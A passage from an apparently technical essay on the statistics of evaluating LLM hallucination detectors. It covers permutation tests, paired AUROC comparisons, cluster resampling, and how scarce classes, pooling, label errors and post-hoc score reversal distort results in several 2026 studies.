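However, the mean AUROC under shuffling is 0.5 by construction. For any two test items, the first is positive and the second negative in exactly as many of the possible shuffles as the reverse. One arrangement counts as correctly ordered and the other as wrongly ordered, so each pair contributes one half on average, and ties already count half. This holds for any scores and any class balance. For example, one method in *PARALLAX* has an AUROC of 1.00 on *HaluEval*, which the paper attributes to answer text in the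 prompt, and its mean under shuffling is still 0.500.

The mean of the shuffled AUROCs would be informative if the researchers also shuffled the training labels and retrained the probe each time. A mean well above 0.5 could then indicate that test items had leaked into training. With a fixed probe, only the spread is useful, because it shows how far the AUROC could vary by chance.

The spread hardly matters for the strong results. *PARALLAX*'s probe DRIFT has an AUROC of 0.915 on *HaluBench*, which has 250 items in each class. If the AUROC was computed on all 500 items, the standard deviation under shuffling the labels is 0.026, so the result is 16 standard deviations above chance.

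The spread matters much more on *RAGTruth*, which has 153 hallucinations among 500 answers. A probe trained on artificially corrupted answers has an AUROC of 0.571 there. *PARALLAX* says that this probe beats chance, but also that no method does so significantly in permutation tests. It reports no p-values. If the test used all 500 answers, the standard deviation under shuffling is 0.028 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.006. If it used only the held-out fifth that the paper describes, the standard deviation is about 0.063 and the p-value is about 0.13.

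The bootstrap intervals suggest that the full collections were used. DRIFT's interval on *HaluBench* is 0.889 to 0.938, about as wide as the Hanley–McNeil formula gives for 500 items and less than half the width it gives for 100. The interval on *TruthfulQA* also fits the full collection. Even with the full collections, a Bonferroni correction for the 22 methods raises the p-value from 0.006 to about 0.13. However, the same results table lists another method at 0.78 on *RAGTruth*, far above what shuffling would produce and above the range of 0.43 to 0.57 that the paper gives for all methods.

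Thirty shuffles would be too few for such a correction anyway, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 0.032. A cut-off of 0.05/22 needs at least 439 shuffles.

### Comparing two detectors on the same items

The gain in precision from testing two detectors on the same outputs depends on how closely their results move together. The variance of the difference between their AUROCs is

SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂,

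where r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates over repeated test sets.

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to test a detector that needs little compute. The detector measures how strongly a model favours one candidate for the first meaningful token of its answer. If H is the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the confidence score is 1 − H/log 100. The main competing method generates ten more answers and measures how many agree in meaning with the original.

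Gabriel and Wang tested three models on 1,000 questions each from *PopQA* and *TriviaQA*. For each of the six combinations of model and dataset, they ran a paired bootstrap with 1,000 redraws of the questions and counted how often semantic agreement did at least as well as their first-token score. The first-token score had the higher AUROC in all six cases, by 0.027 on average, but the difference was significant in only three. They therefore describe their method as matching semantic agreement rather than beating it.

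Testing both detectors on the same questions (pairing) made the comparison more precise for Llama-3.1-8B on *PopQA*, where the AUROCs were 0.887 and 0.874. The one-sided p-value of 0.082 implies a standard error of about 0.009 for the difference. If each detector had been tested on its own 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.020 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, and the p-value would be near 0.26.

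None of these comparisons had a scarce class. The smallest class contained 190 items, and Llama's *PopQA* test had 270 correct answers. If that test had only five correct answers, the standard error of the difference could rise to about 0.07, and the gap would have to exceed 0.11 to be significant, which very few published improvements do.

A paired DeLong test can also be badly overconfident with few positives. Suppose there are plenty of negatives and the five positives have these placement values:

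| Hallucination | Detector A | Detector B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The AUROCs are 0.882 and 0.820, with a mean difference of 0.062 and a standard error of 0.011 for that difference. A normal approximation gives a two-sided p-value below one in ten million, while the t distribution gives about 0.004.

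An exact test is even more cautious. Its null hypothesis is that the detectors are interchangeable, so their placement values can be swapped for any hallucination. With five hallucinations, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to swap or keep the values, and only two give a mean difference of at least 0.062 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, the smallest possible with five positives. This two-sided test can reach the 5% level only with six or more.

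### Resampling by cluster

When two detectors are compared on answers that each contain several claims, the cluster bootstrap should resample whole answers and keep both detectors' scores for every claim in them, so that each resample gives a paired difference. The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals, which helps when there are few answers with many claims each, but the intervals can be too wide when each answer has only a few claims.

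Questions shared across models also create clusters. Gabriel and Wang used the same 1,000 questions for all three models, so their six comparisons aren't independent. An interval for the average gain on one dataset should come from redrawing questions and using all three models' answers to each question drawn.

With few clusters, an interval calculated from a formula can be more reliable than one from resampling. In Anglin's simulations, each person was a cluster of about 30 texts, and the ordinary cluster bootstrap covered the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two artificial successes and two artificial failures, had 93.0% coverage after a correction for the effective sample size. Also using the t distribution to correct for the number of people raised coverage to 94.7%.

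For AUROC with plenty of negatives, the equivalent method averages the placement values within each answer and treats the averages as the data. With 30 hallucinated claims spread evenly over six answers, the standard error is the standard deviation of the six averages divided by √6, and the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96. Anglin's simulations don't include AUROC, so the coverage of this interval is unknown.

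Permutation tests must also account for claims clustered within answers. With 30 hallucinated claims and many negatives, shuffling labels individually suggests that an AUROC of 0.59 is enough to beat chance. If the 30 claims come from six answers with an intra-class correlation of 0.5, the AUROC must be about 0.65. Swapping whole sets of labels between answers with the same number of claims preserves the clusters, but with only a few answers there may be too few distinct swaps to reach a small p-value.

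## Published detector tests that rest on a handful of cases

In Cherif's benchmark *HalluScan*, the highest AUROC of any detector on a whole dataset is 0.932, based on five hallucinations. All five came from one of the four models tested, and on that model's answers alone the same detector has an AUROC of 0.778. Several of the benchmark's other main results are fragile for similar reasons. A second 2026 study's claim about how detectors rank is also fragile, because it depends on 12 correct answers from one model and five from another.

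### What the pooled 0.932 hides

Cherif gave four small models the same 150 questions, 50 each from *TruthfulQA*, *Natural Questions* (real Google queries) and ARC-Challenge. A program labelled the 600 answers by comparing them with the reference answers, and six detectors then scored each one.

The detector that scored 0.932 is self-consistency. It breaks five sampled answers into claims and measures how many claims each pair of answers shares. The hallucination score is 1 minus the average overlap. Its results on ARC-Challenge follow.

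| Answers from | Hallucinations | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5 | 45 | 0.778 |
| The other three models | 0 | 150 | undefined |
| All four, pooled | 5 | 195 | 0.932 |

The pooled AUROC compares each hallucination with 45 correct answers from SmolLM2 and 150 from other models. It is therefore a weighted average,

0.932 = (45/195) × 0.778 + (150/195) × x,

where x is the AUROC for SmolLM2's hallucinations against the other models' correct answers. Solving for x gives 0.98. More than three quarters of the pairs compare answers from different models, and the detector gets nearly all of those right.

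A detector can do well on such pairs without recognising hallucinations. If SmolLM2 varies its wording more than the other models do, its answers will get higher scores whether they are right or wrong. A rule that only ranks every SmolLM2 answer above every answer from the other models would order all 150 between-model pairs correctly and tie the other 45. Its AUROC would be (150 + 45/2)/195, or 0.885, which is just inside Cherif's bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976.

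The gap between SmolLM2's AUROC of 0.778 and the pooled 0.932 is unlikely to be due to chance. If SmolLM2's 45 correct answers were drawn at random from all 195, their AUROC against the same five hallucinations would have a standard deviation of at most 0.033. The observed value is more than four standard deviations below the pooled one, so SmolLM2's correct answers tend to get higher scores than the other models' correct answers.

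A more favourable explanation is that some of SmolLM2's correct answers may be lucky guesses. A model that is guessing should give inconsistent answers, so the detector would be picking up real uncertainty rather than a quirk of the model's style. One check would be to see whether SmolLM2's scores are still higher on the easiest of the questions that all four models answered correctly.

The pooled figure would also be right for a company that mixes answers from all four models and wants to find the worst. But most users run one model and need to know which of its answers to distrust. For SmolLM2 alone, the AUROC is 0.778, with a logit interval of 0.45 to 0.94 based on the Hanley–McNeil formula. Bootstrapping the pooled answers can't show whether the pooled figure holds for a single model, because every resample has roughly the same mix of models.

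*The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes the same effect with two kinds of hallucination, which it calls Ghost and Flickering. If both kinds face the same correct answers, then

overall AUROC = π × AUROC for Ghost + (1 − π) × AUROC for Flickering,

where π is the share of hallucinations that are Ghost. That share varies a lot between models, so a detector's overall AUROC can change from one model to another even if it handles each kind equally well in both. With five hallucinations the mix also varies by luck. If a detector's AUROC were 0.5 on one kind and 0.95 on the other, one hard case in five would give an expected AUROC of 0.86, and three in five would give 0.68.

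Cherif repeatedly says that the 0.932 comes from only five positives and should be interpreted cautiously. In the limitations section, Cherif adds that a single model produced all five and calls the interval wide. But the interval spans only 0.09, which is much too narrow for five positives. A logit interval for the same result runs from 0.55 to 0.99. Cherif is also less cautious in the recommendations, telling practitioners that self-consistency excels where hallucinations are rare, even though ARC-Challenge is the only such dataset in the benchmark.

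### Pooling the three datasets

Pooling also affects the benchmark's main ranking, even though that ranking uses all 600 answers. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own answer, comes first with an AUROC of 0.688, and self-consistency comes second with 0.638. Cherif therefore recommends self-evaluation as the default.

The hallucination rate is 2.5% for ARC-Challenge, 74% for *Natural Questions* and 93% for *TruthfulQA*. Together, the three datasets contain about 339 hallucinations and 261 correct answers. AUROC compares each hallucination with each correct answer, and 87% of these pairs span two datasets. A rule that ranks every *TruthfulQA* answer first, then *Natural Questions*, then ARC-Challenge, without reading any of them, would have an AUROC of 0.91, well above that of any detector in the benchmark.

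The top two detectors switch places if only pairs from the same dataset count. Averaging the datasets' AUROCs, weighted by their number of pairs, gives 0.67 for self-consistency and 0.60 for self-evaluation. Self-evaluation's overall lead therefore comes entirely from comparing answers across datasets.

Cherif reports a similar reversal. Self-consistency leads 0.686 to 0.627 when averaged over the nine model-dataset combinations that have both classes. The paper attributes this to the 0.932 on ARC-Challenge, but the only ARC-Challenge result among the nine is SmolLM2's 0.778. Self-consistency still leads within datasets, 0.65 to 0.59, when ARC-Challenge is left out.

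A bootstrap interval for the difference between the two averages runs from −0.123 to 0.014, so Cherif doesn't count the difference as significant. That bootstrap resamples the nine AUROCs as if each were a single measurement, ignoring how uncertain each one is. SmolLM2's result, which is based on five hallucinations, therefore gets the same weight as any other.

### Three correct answers behind the top score

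The best AUROC for a single model is 0.915, for self-consistency on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to *TruthfulQA*. Only 14 of the 200 *TruthfulQA* answers were correct, and the paper doesn't report how many of those came from each model. Readers can work out the counts from the printed scores, because the numbers of correct and incorrect answers limit the values an AUROC can take.

Three correct answers and 47 hallucinations form 141 pairs, and 129/141 rounds to 0.915. One, two, four or five correct answers can't produce that value. The same check on the other models' reported *TruthfulQA* scores leaves only one way to divide the 14 correct answers: three for Qwen2.5-1.5B, four for StableLM2, five for SmolLM2 and two for Qwen2.5-3B. This assumes 50 labelled answers per model and correct rounding.

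If the scores were unrelated to the labels, the three correct answers would rank this low in about one test in 190. That would be fairly strong evidence for a detector chosen in advance, but this result is the best of 54. Treating the three correct answers as the scarce class gives a logit interval of 0.38 to 0.99.

The worst result, 0.307 for semantic entropy on Qwen2.5-3B, is based on only two correct answers. Cherif cites the gap between 0.915 and 0.307 as evidence that the choice of detector matters. It may well matter, but with two or three correct answers per test, a wide gap between the best and worst of 54 results would be expected even if it didn't.

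### An audit with 12 and five correct answers

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested detectors on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They gave Llama and Qwen models, each with about three billion parameters and compressed to 4-bit precision, 200 *TriviaQA* questions without supporting text. Llama answered 12 correctly and Qwen answered five. Correct answers, which the paper calls the positive class, are therefore the scarce class.

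The paper compares four detectors. Token margin uses the model's own probabilities, and the lexical baseline measures word overlap between the main answer and five sampled answers. The other two, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, also use five sampled answers. The table gives each detector's AUROC with a 95% confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap with 1,000 resamples.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B (12 correct) | Qwen2.5-3B (5 correct) |
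|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |

The intervals are wide, and those for Qwen are probably still too narrow. The Hanley–McNeil formula with a logit interval gives 0.54 to 0.98 for semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.892.

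Mittal and Mittal conclude that the detector rankings "actively invert" between the two models, based on a Spearman correlation of −0.80, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The four detectors' ranks differ by 2, 2, 1 and 3 places, so the squared differences add up to 18 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 18/(4 × 15) = −0.80.

Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways. Against any fixed ranking, one of the 24 is the exact reverse and three others have a correlation of −0.80. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would therefore occur in 4 of 24 cases, or 17% of the time. Even an exact reversal would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08, so no result with four detectors could have been significant at the 5% level. The paper also reports a second rank correlation, a Kendall's tau of −0.667, but it adds no independent evidence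 because it compares the same two rankings.

The 17% is also calculated as if the observed rankings were exact, but the Qwen ranking is very unstable. All four AUROCs lie within 0.036 of each other, and each of the five correct answers accounts for a fifth of each AUROC. If the lexical baseline had ranked one correct answer about 20 places lower among the 195 hallucinations, it would have come first on Qwen as well as on Llama, and the correlation would have been +0.20.

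### Overlapping intervals

The audit's second claim is that the low-compute lexical baseline is "statistically indistinguishable" from SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, because the detectors' intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference between detectors tested on the same questions, so a paired bootstrap like the one Gabriel and Wang used would be a better test.

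On Llama, the lexical baseline scores 0.145 higher than semantic entropy. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.041 and 0.092. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be 1.8 times its standard error, just short of significance. If the correlation were 0.8, it would be 2.3 times its standard error, which is significant. The difference could therefore be real, and anyone could check this with the item-level scores that Mittal and Mittal say they release.

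Before running the experiment, they predicted that the baseline would fall inside the interval of at least one of the two more complex detectors on at least half the models. It did so on both models. Registering a prediction in advance is good practice, but scarcer data make this one easier to confirm, because fewer correct answers mean wider intervals. A stricter prediction would be that the whole interval for the difference between the baseline and a more complex detector lies within a fixed margin, such as 0.05.

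Mittal and Mittal acknowledge that counts of 12 and five correct answers limit statistical power and "should temper claims of a clean detector ranking". They describe the inversion as a counterexample to the assumption that rankings transfer, not as a claim about small models in general.

One counterexample can refute a general rule, but here it would require two detectors that clearly swap places, with one better on Llama and the other better on Qwen. The lexical baseline and semantic entropy are the best candidates, but they differ by only 0.019 on Qwen. The data fit a weaker claim better, that the baseline's advantage is smaller on Qwen than on Llama. Even that change, 0.164, is only about 1.8 standard errors from zero if the paired estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

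The audit didn't run the detectors on a larger model, so it also can't support its conclusion that rankings from larger models fail to carry over. Its results do support the advice to test a detector on the model it will be used with. They also show that a test with five correct answers is little help in choosing between detectors. The ranking might change if Mittal and Mittal asked the same model another 200 questions.

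A small test can still show that a detector performs better than chance. Only five of Qwen's 200 answers were correct, and with that split, shuffling the labels gives AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.13. Even the weakest of the four detectors scored 2.7 standard deviations above chance on Qwen. If the labels are accurate, all four very probably detect some difference between Qwen's correct and incorrect answers.

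### Why so few answers were correct

The labels may be unreliable, because accuracies of 6.0% and 2.5% are very low for *TriviaQA*. *HACK* (2025) reports that three models with seven to nine billion parameters gave the reference answer in all six attempts on about two thirds of the questions. Those models are larger and had different prompts, but size and compression probably don't explain the whole difference.

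Mittal and Mittal count an answer as correct if it matches the reference after some clean-up, with word overlap as a fallback. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) uses a judging model for *TriviaQA* because exact matching can mark "Washington" wrong when the reference is "Washington, D.C." But a manual check of 40 supposed hallucinations in *HACK* found only one where exact matching had been too strict. Matching probably works well when the prompt makes the model give a bare answer and badly when the model replies in full sentences.

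If the audit's labelling rule was too strict, many of the "hallucinations" are correct answers. If Llama's true accuracy was 30%, for example, 48 of its 188 supposed hallucinations would be correct, and the 12 answers labelled correct would mostly be the ones that happened to be short and plainly worded. Short answers also tend to match each other word for word, so the lexical baseline could do well by detecting format instead of truth. Reading 50 of the rejected answers would quickly settle whether the rule was too strict. The paper acknowledges that its *TruthfulQA* accuracy was implausibly high and attributes this to the labels, but it doesn't apply the same check to *TriviaQA*.

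### Leaving out nearly empty classes

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, had the same shortage with much larger models. They tested 13 detection methods on seven datasets and four models, and obtained an AUROC for 26 of the 28 dataset-model pairs. Both missing results were for Llama 3.3 70B. It can't read the cheque images in one dataset, and all of its labelled answers to long questions about financial documents were hallucinations, so they reported the AUROC for those questions as undefined.

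That dataset has only 30 question sets, and results for the other models on it are fragile too. For GPT-5.4, the 13 methods have AUROCs between 0.435 and 0.725, each averaged over five test folds of six answers. All 13 values are multiples of 0.005, which is consistent with each fold having one or two items of the rarer class and implies six to nine such items in total. If the labels were shuffled, the average AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 to 0.15, so even the best method is less than two standard deviations above chance.

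Pawar and colleagues say that close rankings aren't conclusive, because on every dataset the leading method's interval overlaps at least one competitor's. They still count how often each method wins, and their stacked classifier leads or shares the lead in 11 of the 26 combinations. This count gives a win on 30 questions the same weight as a win on 200. The stacked classifier also has three variants that can win, whereas TopK, a simpler score based on token probabilities, has only one. TopK leads in five combinations.

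Another option is to drop such results. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) excludes Llama-3.1-8B's answers to *Natural Questions* because over 95% of them were hallucinations. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the comparison, but a percentage is a poor cut-off because it ignores the number of correct answers. In the on-device audit, a 95% cut-off would remove Qwen, with 97.5% hallucinations, but keep Llama, with 94% hallucinations and only 12 correct answers. It would also exclude a test with 160 correct answers out of 4,000, which is enough for a fairly precise AUROC.

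Collecting more answers is often possible. Three quarters of Cherif's ARC-Challenge answers came from models that made no labelled errors. SmolLM2 hallucinated on 10% of its questions, so asking that model alone 270 questions would have produced about 27 hallucinations, roughly enough for an interval of ±0.10 at a true AUROC of 0.8. Getting 27 correct answers from Qwen in the audit would take about 1,080 questions. Mittal and Mittal processed 800 answers in about six hours on a single GPU, so 1,080 would take about eight hours at the same speed. *TriviaQA* has more than enough questions, since *HACK* classified about 24,000 of them for each model.

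## Why a detector can score below chance

An AUROC below 0.5 means hallucinations tend to get lower scores than correct answers. With few positives, this often happens by chance. It can also happen because the detector systematically scores hallucinations as safer than correct answers, or because many of the labels are wrong. Testing on new items shows whether the result was due to chance, and reading the labelled hallucinations by hand shows whether it was due to wrong labels. Reversing the score after seeing the result checks neither explanation, and it makes useless detectors look better than chance.

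### How low luck can take the score

A useless detector's AUROC varies between test sets as much as it would if the labels were shuffled. Its variance is (m + n + 1)/(12 × m × n), where m and n are the numbers of positives and negatives. With 5 positives and 195 negatives, the standard deviation is 0.131, so about 95% of useless detectors would score between 0.24 and 0.76. Increasing the negatives to 1,995 barely narrows the range, to between 0.25 and 0.75, whereas having 20 positives among 200 items narrows it to between 0.37 and 0.63. A single cross-validation fold has fewer positives than the full dataset, so its range is wider.

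In Cherif's benchmark, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.30 on ARC-Challenge, where 5 of the 200 answers were hallucinations. That is 1.5 standard deviations below chance, and about one in eight detectors guessing at random would score at least that far from 0.5 in either direction. (Tied scores would make the standard deviation slightly smaller.) Cherif ran six detectors on this dataset. If all six were guessing at random, independently of each other, at least one would score 0.30 or lower about a third of the time.

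Useful detectors can score below 0.5 too. With the same class sizes and the Hanley–McNeil standard error, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 would score below 0.5 in about 23% of test sets, and one with a true AUROC of 0.7 in about 7%.

Testing on more hallucinations would show whether the 0.30 was luck. At SmolLM2's hallucination rate of 10%, another 200 questions would give about 20 positives and 180 negatives. An AUROC of 0.30 on that set would be 2.9 standard deviations below chance. Because the set would come from one model, differences between models could not affect the score, as they did self-consistency's pooled score.

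### Errors that look safer than correct answers

Detectors that compare repeated answers assume that a model's answers vary when it lacks the relevant information. But a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. If its answers vary more on some questions it gets right, the detector will rate those correct answers as riskier than the repeated error.

*The Detectability Gap* measures how much this matters. It samples three answers to each question from four language models and divides the hallucinations into two groups. In a Ghost hallucination, the model gives the same wrong answer at least twice. For example, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays said baseball three times, although he plays football. In a Flickering hallucination, all three answers differ.

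A score based on disagreement between the answers had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96 for Flickering hallucinations across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only 0.34 to 0.55 for Ghosts. Sampling noise doesn't explain all the low values. On *HotpotQA*, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B produced about 355 Ghosts and 232 correct answers, and the AUROC between them was 0.403. With classes of that size, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of 0.024, so the result is four standard deviations below chance. The lowest value, 0.340 for the model Dream, comes from only about 43 Ghosts and 49 correct answers, but it is still 2.6 standard deviations below chance.

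Part of this reversal comes from the study's design, which defines Ghosts by their high agreement and then tests a score that measures disagreement, so Ghosts are bound to score low. The labelling rule adds to the effect by counting a question as correct if any of the three answers contains the reference answer. A model that gives two different wrong answers and one right one therefore gets a "correct" label with a high disagreement score. A stricter rule would probably raise the AUROC for Ghosts.

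To reduce the circularity, *The Detectability Gap* keeps the two groups fixed and measures how much the wording or the meaning varies across the full responses. Ghosts remain harder to detect in all 12 combinations. The groups' AUROCs differ by 0.13 to 0.29 for wording and 0.08 to 0.26 for meaning, compared with 0.35 to 0.46 for the original score.

A detector that doesn't use agreement scores can still rank Ghosts better than chance. Two of the models, Dream and LLaDA, are diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in the words over many steps. A classifier that used only the timing and confidence of those steps within one answer had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghosts. The reversal is therefore a property of agreement scores.

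The overall AUROC can stay above 0.5 despite a reversal in one group. On *HotpotQA*, Dream's Ghosts had an AUROC of 0.34 and its Flickering hallucinations 0.80. Only 28.5% of its hallucinations were Ghosts, so the overall AUROC was still about 0.67. If the two groups' AUROCs stayed the same, Ghosts would have to make up 65% of hallucinations to lower the overall AUROC to 0.5. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations for the other three models, so a share of 65% isn't unusual.

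The mix depends on the model as well as the questions. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions. Of these, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA but Flickering for Dream, and only 17 were the reverse. A score that tends to rank hallucinations above correct answers for one model may therefore rank them below correct answers for another.

Reversals also occur in detectors that use a model's internal activations. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) built artificial responses with known faults to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and counting words, then fed them through Llama 3.1 8B. Irrelevant responses answered a different question, incoherent ones repeated the answer several times with a different number each time, and incomplete ones stopped early.

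They tested three statistics. The hidden score is

(1/T) × Σ log λᵢ,

where T is the number of tokens and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the tokens' hidden states. It is large when those states point in many different directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the states spread over these directions, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The table gives the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects combined.

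| Statistic | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

Each value is from whichever of the model's 32 layers had the highest AUROC. The hidden score therefore ranked incoherent responses as safer than correct ones in at least 97% of pairs at every layer, a reversal that can't be due to luck.

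Repetition is a likely cause. When a response repeats itself, many of its tokens have similar hidden states, which lowers the hidden score. Repeated tokens can also attend to their earlier copies instead of themselves, which would lower the attention score. Matrix entropy, by contrast, tends to be high for long, repetitive responses and low for ones that stop early, because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens. Its AUROC for incomplete responses to the multiplication questions was 0.00.

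Reversing the hidden score would fix its results on incoherent responses but lower its AUROC on irrelevant ones from 0.94 to 0.06, so neither direction works for both faults. However, these are artificial faults in one model, and few real hallucinations repeat the same sentence with changing numbers. On factual errors alone, with the subjects combined, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.57, so it was weak but not reversed.

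A reversal can also be real but too small to matter. In one published test on 2,000 summaries, BERTScore, which compares two texts by the similarity of their word vectors, had an AUROC of 0.468. The 95% interval was 0.442 to 0.493, which excludes the chance value of 0.5, but reversing the score would give an AUROC of only 0.532. BERTScore may fall below chance because a summary that copies its source but changes a name looks more similar to the source than an accurate paraphrase does.

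### Wrong labels

When hallucinations are rare, a small rate of wrong labels can add almost as many false positives as there are real ones. Suppose 5 of 200 answers are hallucinations and a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90. A labeller catches all five but also wrongly flags 2% of the 195 correct answers, which is about four. The real hallucinations still outscore 90% of the correct answers, but the four false ones are ordinary correct answers and outscore only half of the rest on average. The measured AUROC is therefore about

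(5 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.50) / 9 = 0.72.

The same labeller would do little harm on a balanced test set.

| Hallucinations among 200 answers | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.89 |

Even a fairly accurate labelling rule can have this problem. If a rule wrongly flagged 5% of correct answers, a test set of 200 answers with five real hallucinations would also have about ten correct answers labelled as hallucinations.

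Mistakes in the other direction lower the expected AUROC much less. If the labeller misses one of the five hallucinations, it becomes one of 196 negatives, and the expected AUROC falls only from 0.90 to 0.898. The estimate is also less precise, because the test set loses a fifth of its positives.

More generally, let f be the share of labelled hallucinations that are really correct, and g the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinations. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

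measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − f − g).

Such errors pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they can't push a useful detector's expected AUROC below 0.5 unless f + g is more than 1, which would mean that the labels are negatively correlated with the truth. Labelling errors can only explain an AUROC well below 0.5 if they are related to the detector's scores or if chance variation adds to their effect.

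*The Illusion of Progress* compared ROUGE labels with human judgements and found that ROUGE caught most hallucinations but also flagged many correct answers as hallucinations. It also found that a simple score based on response length could rival complex detectors, and that some established detectors lost up to 45.9% of their measured performance when the labels came from a judging model instead of ROUGE.

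Answer length can affect both the labels and the detector's scores. A long, correct answer contains many words that aren't in a short reference answer, so ROUGE may label it a hallucination. If a detector also gives long answers high scores, it will seem to catch these "hallucinations". This may be why a simple detector did so much better on Mistral-7B's answers with ROUGE-L labels than with labels from a judging model.

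Labelling errors can push a detector's measured AUROC below chance if the detector gives long answers low scores. Suppose the earlier test set has five real hallucinations, a labeller wrongly flags 12 long, correct answers as well, and the detector ranks those 12 above only 30% of the other correct answers. The measured AUROC would be about (5 × 0.90 + 12 × 0.30)/17, or 0.48, although the detector's true AUROC is 0.90.

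Mittal and Mittal's on-device audit shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Its detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59 on *TruthfulQA*, where Mittal and Mittal suspect problems with the labels. Random labelling errors would pull AUROCs towards 0.5. But a model that has learned one of the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA* may repeat it consistently, so detectors that rely on agreement between answers could score near or below chance even with perfect labels.

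Correcting the labels by hand and recomputing the AUROC would distinguish the two explanations. The AUROC should rise if the labels were at fault, but would stay below chance if the reversal is real. This takes little work when positives are scarce, because most of the distortion in the AUROC comes from answers wrongly labelled as hallucinations, and there are few labelled hallucinations to read. Cherif's ARC-Challenge test has only five.

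### Reversing the score after seeing the labels

Faced with an AUROC of 0.30, a researcher may decide that the score was pointing the wrong way, reverse it and report 0.70. But a researcher who would do this whenever the result is below 0.5 is really reporting the larger of A and 1 − A, which can never be worse than chance. For a useless detector, the average of this number is about

0.5 + 0.8 × the standard deviation of AUROC.

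With 5 positives and 195 negatives, that is 0.60.

| Positives among 200 items | Average AUROC of a useless detector after reversal | AUROC that 5% of useless detectors exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

A bootstrap interval around the reversed score doesn't correct for choosing the direction after seeing the results, because it treats the direction as fixed in advance. A permutation test can correct for this if the researcher picks the better direction again after each shuffle of the labels. This amounts to a two-sided test, and for an AUROC of 0.70 with five positives it gives a p-value of about 0.13.

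Cherif found that three of the six detectors in the benchmark gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinations, the opposite of what they are supposed to do. The three were semantic entropy, a judging model that checks claims, and retrieval-augmented verification, which looks up evidence for each claim. To compare the detectors fairly, Cherif replaced each of these three detectors' scores s with 1 − s, and openly described the reversal as a finding about small models.

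According to the paper, semantic entropy can score below chance because small models converge on common misconceptions when they hallucinate but phrase correct answers in varied ways. Cherif says the other two detectors give nearly the same score to every answer, so they hardly separate hallucinations from correct answers in either direction. That is a reason to expect an AUROC near 0.5, but not to reverse the scores.

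The explanation for semantic entropy doesn't fit the benchmark's other results well. Under that explanation, the reversal should be clearest on *TruthfulQA*, but semantic entropy's AUROC there is 0.45 after the reversal, so it was 0.55 before. Self-consistency also compares five sampled answers, and on ARC-Challenge it ranked the same five hallucinations as much less consistent than the correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.932. Both results could be right if the sampled answers differed in wording but not in meaning. Reading the 25 sampled answers would show whether they did.

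The next table gives each detector's AUROC before and after the reversal. The pooled figures use all 600 answers. The averages cover the nine model-dataset combinations that had both classes, and come from the differences between detectors that Cherif prints. The last row is a detector that Cherif did not reverse. It uses natural language inference (NLI) to judge whether evidence supports each claim.

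| Detector | Pooled, original | Pooled, reversed | Average, original | Average, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Judging model | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Retrieval-augmented verification | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| NLI | 0.58 | – | 0.48 | – |

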